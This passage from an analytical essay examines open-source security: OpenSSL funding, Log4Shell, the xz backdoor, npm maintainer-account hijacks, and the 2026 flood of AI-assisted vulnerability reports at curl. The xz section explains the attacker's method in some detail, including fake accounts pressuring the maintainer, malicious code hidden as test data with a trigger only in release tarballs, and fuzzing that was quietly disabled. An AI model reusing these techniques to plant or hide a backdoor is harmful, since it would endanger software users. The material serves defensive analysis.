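The "individuals" are people whom OpenSSL does not link to an organization, so some may have been paid. Even if all were volunteers, they wrote at most about a quarter of the commits and did about 3% of the reviews. As in the Linux kernel, unpaid people write a larger share of the code than they approve. Twelve years earlier, one unsalaried developer had approved more than half of OpenSSL's changes.

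In *Who Pays for Open Source*, Sapkota (2026) told OpenSSL's October conference that the library is written "overwhelmingly by paid engineers" and said this corrected stories about exhausted volunteers. Sapkota manages the corporation's contracts and has an interest in making this claim. The claim is clearly right about reviews, but "overwhelmingly" is a little strong for commits. The paid work also results from 12 years of fundraising after a disaster, which most libraries have not had.

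Serious flaws still turn up in OpenSSL, even with paid staff. *OpenSSL Fixes DTLS Memory Leak* (Lojo, 2026) reports that the project fixed a high-severity vulnerability in September 2026. The vulnerability affected DTLS, a variant of TLS, and could leak memory or crash programs. But the project by then had employees to handle it and the many other reports that arrived in 2026.

### Log4Shell and the projects nobody chose

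The CII was meant to protect critical open-source software in general, and OpenSSL was the project it was most likely to help. A fairer test of the wider program came in December 2021, with a vulnerability in Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record what they do.

Log4j replaced certain instructions in a record with information from elsewhere, including from other computers. An attacker could type such an instruction into a login form as a username. The server would record the failed login, and Log4j would follow the instruction, contact a computer that the attacker controlled and run whatever code it sent back. The attacker needed no password, only a way to get text into the records, such as a chat message in the game Minecraft.

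The feature had been in Log4j since 2013. The code did what its developers intended, unlike Heartbleed, which came from a forgotten check. A reviewer who asked only whether the feature worked would have approved it. Security researchers publicly demonstrated attacks on the underlying Java mechanism in 2016, but nobody told Log4j's maintainers that their library was exposed to them until five years later.

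Log4j's maintainers were a small group of volunteers within the Apache Software Foundation. One of the most active, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job as a software architect and worked on Log4j in his spare time. Chen Zhaojun, who worked on the cloud security team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported the flaw to the project on November 24, 2021. The maintainers published a fix about two weeks later, after attacks had begun. The first fix was incomplete, and they had to publish several more releases before the end of December.

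Log4j was not among the 11 projects that the CII had funded. The Linux Foundation later tried to work out which projects mattered most, and in February 2020 it published a preliminary census with Harvard that listed the ten most widely used packages outside JavaScript. The list included two Java logging packages but not Log4j.

This was partly bad luck, since any short list leaves out something important, but the initiative also couldn't afford a long one. At $550,000 per project, its first $3.9 million would have paid for seven projects like OpenSSL. Giving 500 libraries the same help would have cost $275 million. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated Log4Shell in 2022, thought a security review in 2013 could have caught the problem, but the volunteers didn't have the resources for one.

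Log4j received no grants, so Log4Shell is not evidence of whether paid developers make a project safer. It does show that the program reached little of the software that companies depend on, and that it is difficult to tell in advance where the next dangerous flaw will be. Funders have often chosen projects in response to a crisis instead. OpenSSL got its money after Heartbleed. The CII offered help to the maintainer of Bash, a program for typing commands, after a severe flaw was found in it in September 2014. The German government's fund began paying for work on Log4j after Log4Shell.

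By then the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which the Linux Foundation set up in 2020, had replaced the CII. Its broader program of training, tools and standards could reach more projects than salaries for a few developers could. In May 2022, it presented a two-year plan costing about $150 million, and companies initially pledged roughly $30 million. Alpha-Omega, which began two months after Log4Shell, gives larger grants to selected projects. OpenSSF (2025) reported $663,000 in funding for its technical initiatives that year, excluding Alpha-Omega's grants. That is only slightly more than the CII gave to OpenSSL alone. Most libraries that might need a reviewer, such as the calendar library, still have to find their own.

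## The xz backdoor and the volunteer who maintained the code alone

In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a set of free compression programs that Lasse Collin had maintained since 2009 without pay. The project's second maintainer had inserted the backdoor after doing useful work for more than two years under the name "Jia Tan". The attacker was able to get into the project because it was short of people. Heartbleed, by contrast, was an accidental bug that lasted because too few people were looking at OpenSSL's code.

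### A small library inside the login program

xz makes files smaller for storage and download. Collin designed its format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and its files are about 30% smaller than those of the older program gzip. Linux distributions, which are ready-to-install versions of Linux such as Debian and Fedora, therefore use it in many of their basic tools. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, list package installers and the Linux kernel itself among its users. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). About ten people were active in the project's chat channel.

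The attack targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't need xz, but several distributions, including Debian and Fedora, had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, the program that starts and stops services on most Linux computers. Systemd's code loaded xz, so code hidden in xz could run inside OpenSSH and let in anyone who held the right secret key. OpenSSH's own developers had little reason to review xz, because their version didn't use it.

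### Seven messages

Jia Tan sent a small first patch to the xz mailing list on October 29, 2021. The patches from the following months look harmless even in hindsight. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from the project's public messages.

In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar complained that one of Jia Tan's patches was still pending, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May, an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologized for being slow, said his resources were "too limited," and added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that he was still interested, but that long-term mental health issues, among other things, limited what he could do. He also pointed out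 that xz was "an unpaid hobby project."

Ens replied that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. On June 29, Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already."

The timeline lists only seven messages from Kumar and Ens, spread over two months. Many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, so whoever was behind Jia Tan probably invented both people. Collin had no easy way to know this, because real users write messages like theirs too.

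### Two years of useful work

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add changes to xz directly, and was publishing its releases by March 2023. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's commits, messages and GitHub activity and found malicious code in only eight commits, all from 2024. Most of the lines Jia Tan changed were in documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced new versions and reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

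These jobs earn little credit, so a newcomer who does them for two years is unusual. The newcomer's work might seem suspicious, but it is also the help that overloaded maintainers hope for. Przymus and Durieux concluded that an attacker who works this way is very hard to tell apart from an enthusiastic, honest contributor.

Other projects then trusted Jia Tan because Collin did. In March 2023, Jia Tan became xz's main contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service, with Collin's approval. A few months later, Jia Tan asked Google to switch off part of the testing, which made the remaining tests less likely to expose the backdoor. Google's system automatically labeled the request as ready to accept because it came from one of xz's registered maintainers.

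Andres Freund, the engineer who found the backdoor, told podcast hosts Leventhal and Cantrill (2024) that he suspected it was the work of a team in which less experienced people used techniques that others had built for them. If he was right, xz's busiest apparent volunteer was probably being paid.

### Why reading the repository was not enough

Jia Tan added the hidden code on February 23, 2024, and published version 5.6.0 the next day. Version 5.6.1, with a revised backdoor, followed on March 9.

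Anyone could read xz's repository, the public store of its code and change history. But distributions often build software from a package that the maintainer prepares for each release. The package normally differs from the repository because it includes files that tools generate to make the program easier to build.

Most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as test data. Developers of a compression program need damaged and unusual files to test it, and nobody can read these files the way they read source code. The part that activated the hidden code was only in the package, in a file that looked like the usual generated ones. In *xz backdoor*, Collin (writing as Larhzu, 2024) noted that the test files were harmless without that part.

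A programmer who read all the source code in the repository would therefore have had almost no chance of finding the backdoor. One clue was that version 5.6.0 added test files that no test used, but Freund noticed this only after he had started investigating.

People who ran the new version had better clues. By March 4, tests on Red Hat's systems were reporting memory errors caused by the backdoor. A project's maintainer would normally investigate such errors, but at xz that maintainer was Jia Tan, the attacker. Jia Tan published a misleading fix and then changed the hidden files so that the errors stopped.

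### Half a second

Freund works on the database PostgreSQL. In March 2024, he was measuring whether a colleague's change would slow it down by a percent or two. To get clean measurements, he checked what else was running on the computer and saw the login program using a surprising amount of processor time. It was only rejecting login attempts from strangers, which internet servers do all day. His public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), shows that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it.

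Freund told Leventhal and Cantrill that he stopped and resumed the investigation a couple of times. He might not have pursued it if his automated tests hadn't produced a strange error about a month earlier, after some software updates. Both problems led to xz's library, which the login program had no reason to use. After a couple of hours he was sure something was wrong, and he reported it a few days later. Part of the delay came from testing a copy of xz from the repository, which worked normally, and for a while he suspected Debian's packager.

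He did much of this on a day he kept free of meetings, so Microsoft was presumably paying for at least some of his time. Nobody had asked him to check xz, but he was probably not a volunteer in the sense used so far.

On March 28, Freund told Debian and a private mailing list for distributions' security teams about the backdoor. Debian returned to an older version of xz the same day. Freund published his findings on March 29. A day later, Debian stopped building new packages so that it could reinstall its build machines.

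The backdoored versions had reached Debian's "unstable" and "testing" editions, Fedora's development edition and the test release of Fedora 40, which people use mostly to try software before its general release. To get the new versions adopted sooner, Jia Tan had emailed a Fedora developer and filed a request with Ubuntu, and an account named Hans Jansen had lobbied Debian. Przymus and Durieux knew of no case of anyone using the backdoor. The backdoor became public 34 days after version 5.6.0 came out, whereas the vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied had lasted more than four years on average.

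### Openness or luck

About two weeks later, Tidelift argued that xz "shows the open source model working." An outsider had been able to examine the code, trace the problem and report it before most users were exposed. Tidelift thought that if the attacker had instead taken a job at a commercial software company and tampered with its secret code, people would have been far less likely to notice in time.

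Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) took the opposite view, that the world "got really lucky." An engineer, Andres Freund, had found the backdoor more or less by accident, weeks before it would have reached Debian and Red Hat Linux. Freund's own account is closer to this view. Posting on LWN as andresfreund (2024), he wrote in *A backdoor in xz* that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences."

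The disagreement is partly about different steps, noticing the problem and tracing it. A customer of a closed product could also have noticed a slow login, which takes no source code. But that customer could then only have complained to the manufacturer, and the complaint might have reached the attacker. Freund could compare the package with the repository himself, and another programmer, Florian Weimer, extracted the malicious code for others to study. Openness explains well why the tracing took only days, but much less about why anyone started. Freund thought he would probably have noticed nothing if the attackers had disguised their code less heavily, because the disguise caused most of the delay.

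Still, a discovery can be lucky for the person who makes it even if someone was likely to make it. Freund is a good example of the testers in Raymond's long version of Linus's law. Suppose 20 people as persistent as Freund were using the test editions, each with a 5% chance per month of tracing some oddity back to xz. The chance that at least one would do so within a month is 64%, and whoever succeeded would describe a string of coincidences. With only three such people, the chance is 14%.

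Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth, but the distributions' records from March 2024 might show whether anyone else was still suspicious after version 5.6.1. A second investigation that was close to succeeding would suggest that the discovery wasn't just luck, as the second discovery of Heartbleed does for that bug. Distributions could also add a harmless half-second delay to a test edition, with the knowledge of the people in charge, and count how many users trace its cause.

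One reply to Freund on Mastodon argued that xz was very probably not the first case of its kind, only the first that anyone noticed. A single discovery can't settle this. If people catch 90% of such backdoors, there is about one undetected case for every nine known ones, and if they catch 10%, about nine for every known one. The most useful evidence would be a systematic search of old releases for other backdoors. Programmers have since written a tool that scans distributions' packages for similar tricks. Finding many old backdoors would support the view that catching xz was luck. Finding none would be reassuring but weaker evidence, since a scanner mostly finds the tricks it was designed to detect.

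### Help as a method of attack

OpenSSL would have benefited from more contributors in 2013, but at xz a new contributor planted the backdoor. Volunteers can help with triage only once a project trusts them, and an attacker can also earn that trust.

A maintainer who accepts help may still be making a sensible choice. Suppose one in 1,000 long-term helpers is an attacker. The risk is small for a single maintainer who needs to share the work. But a company whose software includes 1,000 projects that each accepted one long-term helper has a 63% chance of depending on at least one attacker.

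The day after the news broke, Wichmann (2024) observed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, a reply to Freund's report, that the attack would make it even harder for an overloaded maintainer to accept significant help.

Signs of similar attempts soon appeared. On April 15, 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) described a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The senders had different names but overlapping email addresses. They urged the foundation to fix critical vulnerabilities in one project, without specifying any, and asked to become its maintainers although they had hardly contributed to it. The foundation refused to make them maintainers. It had also seen a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects that it doesn't host. The emails resemble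 the pressure on Collin, but they don't prove that the senders planned a backdoor.

Most of the successful attacks that followed were faster and cruder, with attackers stealing a maintainer's access instead of earning their own. In September 2025, attackers used a fake support email to trick the maintainer Josh Junon into giving up his login for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, then used it to publish malicious versions of 18 packages.

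The attack on axios, a popular library for making web requests, took more preparation. Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, said the attackers had tailored the deception "specifically to me," according to The Hacker News (2026), which attributed the attack to a North Korean group. They posed as the founder of a real company, invited him to a convincing company chat and arranged a video meeting. There he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The "update" he installed gave the attackers control of his computer and, through it, his npm account.

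*Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces Saayman's timeline. The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC on March 31, 2026, and outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes. When they reported it on the project's page, the attacker used Saayman's account to delete their reports. Another contributor then alerted the community and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions at 03:15. As at xz, the attacker controlled the place where reports arrived, but axios had a second person who could raise the alarm. The quick detection by outsiders supports the many-eyes claim, although the attack lasted nearly three hours, which is plenty of time for automated systems to install a popular package.

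Such attacks continued through 2026. In August, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that malware had spread through more than 400 packages. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traced the infection of hundreds of packages to one compromised account. In November, attackers used maintainers' accounts to publish a backdoor in a package called bee-js (Socket, *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2*, 2026).

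### Which remedies would have worked

Paying for a second maintainer is the remedy best suited to the xz attack, because Collin would not have needed a stranger's help. Lins and colleagues expected well-funded maintainers to spend more time on review, delegate fewer sensitive tasks and be more expensive to bribe. But if a funder had asked Collin in 2022 whom to hire, he might well have recommended Jia Tan. The money would have kept the attacker out only if the funder had also checked who the new maintainer was.

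Paying maintainers doesn't protect their accounts, either. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* that attackers had put backdoors in 32 packages that Red Hat published under its own name.

Projects can check identities without paying anyone. Debian's package maintainers meet in person and check each other's identity documents before they accept a new member's signing key. Such checks would have made Jia Tan's work riskier and more expensive, but not impossible, since attackers can steal an identity or bribe its owner. Lins and colleagues also warned that revealing maintainers' identities could expose people who work on privacy tools to repression.

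Another proposal is to require several people to approve each release. Jia Tan signed the malicious packages with a valid personal key, so checking the signature didn't expose them. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) argues that if xz had required approval from two out of three people, the attacker would have had to compromise a second key or get the release past a second person. This is an on-paper analysis that nobody has tested on the real case. To catch the extra code, the second person would have had to inspect the package and not just the repository. Even if two honest approvers each had an independent 20% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one would notice is only 36%. The project also couldn't find even one spare maintainer, so it would have struggled to recruit enough approvers.

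Reproducible builds let anyone check that a finished program matches its source code. But the attacker made the crucial addition to xz when creating the release package from the repository, so anyone who rebuilt the program from that package would have got the same backdoored version and found nothing wrong. To see a difference, they would have had to rebuild it from the repository, which would have produced a clean program.

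Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day Freund reported the backdoor, and Tidelift recommended moving away from generated files in releases. An attacker with Jia Tan's access could still put the whole backdoor in the repository, but anyone reading the repository could then see the code.

npm has a related safeguard called provenance, a signed record of which repository and build system a package came from. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of a programming tool, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reported another such case in September. The record correctly identifies where a package was built, but an attacker who controls that process gets a valid record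 too.

The change that came closest to stopping the xz attack was part of a routine effort to reduce systemd's dependencies and had nothing to do with maintainers. On February 29, 2024, a developer proposed that systemd load xz only when needed, and the project accepted the change on March 5. Once distributions had adopted it, the backdoor would apparently no longer have reached the login program. Freund suspected that the attackers had rushed their release because of this work, which might explain why the release was sloppy enough for him to notice.

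Ginn and Arasaratnam recommended many of these precautions but admitted that these would not stop a persistent attacker, and called good support for maintainers the main deterrent. After the attack, xz got more help. Przymus and Durieux counted 322 people who became active in the project, only five of whom had been active during the attack's last stage, and a long-term contributor became the second maintainer. But Collin still had to check more than two years of Jia Tan's work, and he did not publish clean releases until May 29. He opened a donation account in January 2025, almost ten months after the discovery.

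## What happened when AI made flaws cheap to find

For most of the history of open source, few people had the skill and time for the kind of laborious code review that exposed Heartbleed. In 2025 and 2026, AI models took over much of that work. Anyone could use a model to read a public project's code and list suspected vulnerabilities, while the number of maintainers hardly changed. These two years are therefore a good test of Linus's law, although the tools reached nearly every project at about the same time, leaving no unaffected projects for comparison.

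The best public record comes from curl, which transfers data for billions of phones, cars and servers. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost 30 years ago and writes about its vulnerability reports nearly every week. Companies that buy support contracts pay for Stenberg and a few others to work on curl, so it is not purely a volunteer project.

### From invented flaws to real ones

In September 2025, curl was getting three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Several maintainers usually worked on each report, and an assessment took hours to days. Only a small fraction of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

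Many of the rest were worthless text from chatbots. In the October 2026 talk, Stenberg showed one that blamed a function that doesn't exist and included a made-up crash. On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying bug bounties and left HackerOne, where people had submitted their reports. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to send junk and expected the best reporters to keep submitting reports without payment, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). The project returned to HackerOne in March because GitHub had not worked well enough as a replacement, but did not bring back the bounties.

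The reports that arrived from then on were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before AI-written reports became common. More of the remaining reports also described real bugs.

Ending the bounty could explain the drop in bad reports but not the rise in good ones. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed." People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Wireshark and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and those projects are unlikely to have all changed their rules in the same month. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that by October curl had received hundreds of reports within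 a few months, all written with some help from AI. Reports of invented flaws had almost disappeared, though in the weekly email of August 14 (2026) Stenberg mentioned banning someone whose AI had misled them.

### Good reports take longer

Raymond thought a small core of developers could cope with a large crowd because the crowd's reports would be good. At curl the reports did become good, but the core developers' work got harder. Maintainers need only minutes to reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but an accurate report is often hundreds of lines long and may describe a real mistake, so they have to work out whether an attacker could use it. AI models are still poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability, though Stenberg added that human reporters are too.

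In April 2026, curl received a report every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg's weekly email of April 18 (2026). The rate fell in August and then rose again. Over one weekend in October and the days after it, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's email of October 24 (2026). The table shows what these rates would mean if an average report took eight hours of the team's time.

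| Period | Reports | Team hours per week | Hours per member, for seven people |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | 28 | 4 |
| April 2026 | One every 20 hours | 67 | 10 |
| Peak in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 560 | 80 |

Eight hours is a guess. Duplicates take less time, and the peak was short. But even at the April rate, the work takes each member a full working day every week, and some members have other jobs to do.

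The team did not grow to match. Stenberg (2026) listed seven members in May, as many as the year before, and one of them stepped down in October. Stenberg's email of October 16 (2026) also said that the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop working on it in April 2027. The announcement, as Stenberg quoted it, gave no reason, so the decision may be unrelated to the reports of flaws. Stenberg doubted that new maintainers would appear in time.

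By May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on reports, as *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes. Each report meant checking the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the flaw had entered the code and writing a public notice. In July, the project refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers went back to reviewing new features and enjoyed their work again.

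The pause was also a small test of whether companies would pay for support. Curl kept supporting paying customers throughout July, so a worried company could have bought a contract, but none did. Stenberg concluded that companies weren't worried. Free-riding would explain the lack of new contracts just as well, because a company that waited until August would get the same fixes for free.

### What all those finders found

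The part of Linus's law about finding flaws held up very well. In May, curl's maintainers projected 55 CVEs for 2026. They had published 45 by mid-September, according to Stenberg's email of September 18, and a single release on October 14 added another 24, bringing the total to 69, compared with 188 in the project's entire history up to May. Across all software, the CVE program had published 88,601 entries by October 29, 125% more than by the same date in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*.

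Stenberg pointed out that these bugs already existed, so many of the new entries record old flaws that have now been fixed, as happened at OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Most of the flaws in curl were minor. When Stenberg wrote in May, the last severe one dated from October 2023. Many recent reports involve sequences of options that real programs are unlikely to use, unlike the bugs Raymond's testers found, which interfered with their own use of the software.

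Other projects received far more reports too. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to get two or three a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some were now getting hundreds at once, often from people who couldn't answer questions about them. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, according to Poireault's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). OpenSSL employs people to read them, but the calendar library has only two unpaid maintainers. If it went from one report a month to eight, and each report took two evenings of work, each maintainer would lose eight evenings a month.

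Some of this growth came from duplicate reports. In May 2026, according to Poireault, Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable." Several people would run the same AI tool and each send in what it had found, filling the list with duplicates. Raymond's argument for large crowds works best when people search in different ways. If 20 researchers run the same model on the same code, they may send 200 reports about the same ten flaws. Someone has to read each report closely enough to recognize it as a duplicate. According to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, the kernel project responded by moving such reports to a public channel, where researchers can see what others have already sent.

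### Is finding still the hard part?

Filippo Valsorda used to lead security for the programming language Go at Google and now belongs to a company of professional maintainers. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), he argued that maintainers used to owe reporters a quick answer and public credit because reporters found flaws for them and kept quiet until a fix was ready. Now that maintainers and attackers can both run models that find about the same flaws, Valsorda thinks neither the discovery nor the silence is worth much. The scarce work is now deciding which findings are real, and strangers can't do much of it because maintainers have no reason to trust their judgment.

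This reverses Torvalds's old remark to Raymond that finding a problem is the bigger challenge, but the two views are compatible. Torvalds was describing a time when finding a bug took a person's attention and the people who understood the code could usually explain the bug quickly. Understanding bugs is no harder now, but finding them has become so easy that the same few hours needed to understand them are now the bottleneck.

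Valsorda also claimed that a project's security inbox contains about the same share of real vulnerabilities as a model's unfiltered output. Two scans of curl allow a rough check. In May, someone scanned curl with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. The scan produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours' work, the curl team accepted only one. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in November, of which the team accepted five. Across both scans, the team accepted six of 50, or 12%. That is not far below the 15% to 16% for reports that people chose to send in the spring, which suggests that human reporters filtered out very little. The gap may be even smaller, because curl had raised its standards by November.

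The claim about secrecy is weaker. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects must release fixes faster. That would make flaws harder to keep secret, and might make secrecy more valuable while it lasts. Valsorda thought attackers probably face the same triage problem as defenders. Both have to sort through false findings, but an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works, while a maintainer has to deal with all of them.

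Curl's policy takes a middle position. Since October 26, reporters have had to submit minor and medium-severity flaws in public, while more serious ones stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) acknowledged that attackers would get slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws. Stenberg hoped that more people would share the work of handling each report, but did not expect the total work to shrink. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg explained that tags show outsiders which reports are still waiting for a verdict, and that anyone may argue for or against a report.

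This gets around the trust problem that limited triage in the calendar library, because a stranger who can't be trusted with an unpublished flaw can still contribute a good argument about a published one. It is too early to know whether many strangers will. Stenberg credited the verdicts on the 45 November reports to curl's maintainers, who had "worked fiercely" on them for days.

### Can the same tools do the rest?

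Maintainers might be able to clear the flood of reports that AI may have caused by using AI to scan their own code before outsiders do, as curl's maintainers have. By May, tools from three companies had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. AI programs also comment on proposed changes to curl before the maintainers accept them. This may be the most valuable use, because a flaw caught at that stage needs no report, CVE or update. If the calendar library had used such a program eight years ago, the program might have caught the missing length check before release.

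It does less for flaws that are already there. In the October talk, Stenberg cited an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The company sells security products and has reason to stress the problem, but the arithmetic would be similar for anyone who checks findings by hand.

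AI can also write fixes, and a maintainer who receives a correct one saves some time. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had maintainers review AI-written patches and found in March that many of those that passed a project's automated tests were not good enough to merge. Newer models may well do better. In November, a few of the patches AI suggested for curl were almost exactly right, but people had to write most of the fixes, and 11 of the bugs were still open two weeks later. One of the 45 findings had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

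More AI-written changes can also create more work for the people who approve them. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, after a steep rise in changes made with AI. Stenberg suspected that some of these contributors didn't understand what their AI had produced.

The best evidence for the optimists is the work of Joshua Rogers at the security company Aisle. In September, Aisle reported 160 bugs in curl that were not vulnerabilities, many with patches, and the maintainers agreed that most were genuine. By then Rogers was the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl that year, according to Stenberg's email of September 25, 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's leading maintainers, also uses AI to submit fixes, not just reports. One capable person with AI can evidently do far more than find flaws. But Rogers works for a security company,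 and Kroah-Hartman already had the kernel developers' trust.

### What checked reports achieved

GitHub and its owner Microsoft tested this approach in a pilot. As Wolf and Cochran described, it reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. The Taiwanese news article *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026) describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed the duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

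By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws the pilot reported, but only 14 of those fixes had reached a published release. Users of published releases therefore had fixes for 14% of the reported flaws.

Those are good results for a short pilot. The 56% fix rate is much higher than curl's 11% rate of confirmed vulnerabilities in the November scan, though the two measure different things. Some of the 44 unfixed flaws may have been reported recently. But the pilot had no comparison group, so it's unclear how many flaws the maintainers would have fixed with ordinary reports. The six projects, including the image-processing program ImageMagick and the networking library Netty, had all received money from a GitHub security fund and were probably better prepared than most.

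The manual checks took about two days per project. That works out to about an hour per finished report if it means two days of one researcher's time, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers spent two days on every project. Either way, the pilot still required the slow part of triage, and Microsoft paid its own employees to do it. A Netty maintainer said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on the maintainers' limited time. Someone from ImageMagick said that just reading and understanding an ordinary report used to take 30 to 60 minutes.

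### Who stepped in, and for which step

Governments and companies responded quickly in 2026. Poireault counted at least five industry projects announced within about two months, plus a government one. Most of what is known about them is what they aim to do, while the scanning service and the GitHub pilot have published results.

| Program | Who runs it | Main step | Status or result |
|---|---|---|---|
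| OSS Scanner | Anthropic | Finding flaws, with some suggested fixes | In curl, 5 of 45 claimed vulnerabilities confirmed |
| GitHub pilot | GitHub and Microsoft | Finding, triage and suggested fixes | 55 of 99 flaws fixed, 14 fixes released |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Fixing versions that Red Hat's customers use | Announced in May |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Speeding up fixes | Announced in June |
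| Gold Eagle | US government | Receiving reports and coordinating fixes | Announced in July |

The AI companies pay mostly for finding flaws. Anthropic runs the scanning service on its own computers at no charge to the projects, much as Google does with OSS-Fuzz. OpenAI has worked with the security company Trail of Bits, and a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on curl in June. Stenberg wrote in an email on June 12, 2026 that the week had produced 22 issues and that the team had so far accepted one as a vulnerability. These programs help, since almost all of the 45 November findings were at least bugs. They also add to the queue, and after the November scan Stenberg was considering whether curl should leave the program if the findings stayed so minor.

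In June, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) compared 23,019 findings from Anthropic's program with 75 patches. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because many findings may have been false or too minor to need a patch, and maintainers had had only a few weeks to act.

Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat backed with $5 billion, is meant for Red Hat's business customers. As with OpenSSL's support contracts, companies can't benefit from it without paying, so it is easier to finance than a public audit. How much it helps volunteers depends on whether the fixes also reach the original projects in a form their maintainers can use. The security company Chainguard started a similar program, Athena, in June. Chainguard's security chief said banks had used AI to find vulnerabilities they weren't equipped to fix. Banks and their suppliers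 set up their own alliance the same month, and Nvidia announced another in July.

Gold Eagle is supposed to become a national clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The White House said Gold Eagle would use existing government powers and resources, so it may not bring projects any new money. It could help a lot with duplicates by matching the 200 reports from 20 researchers before they reached a maintainer. It would need people who know each project's code to decide which of the ten remaining flaws matter.

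None of this is the same as hiring another maintainer, which Stenberg asked for in May. He wanted more companies that use curl to buy support contracts so the project could pay more developers to share the work, but he did not expect that to happen. He even envied projects that had gained money and staff from past disasters, as OpenSSL did from Heartbleed.

More fixes also mean more updates for users to install. Curl's October release alone required 55 separate patches to three older versions. Maintainers have to install updates too. Stenberg wrote in an email of October 24 that he had upgraded PHP on the blog's site after a flaw that let attackers run code remotely came to light in that programming language, in the same week that curl was getting about ten reports a day. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people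 who work on security, in which 83% worried about the extra maintenance that frequent updates bring and 44% felt prepared for it. The most common reason for putting off a fix was fear of breaking something (28%), ahead of lack of time (22%). Only 30% of the teams had someone responsible for AI threats. Of those teams, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others, though this may simply be because better-run organizations are more likely to have such a person.

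## Whether the comparison holds for open-weight models

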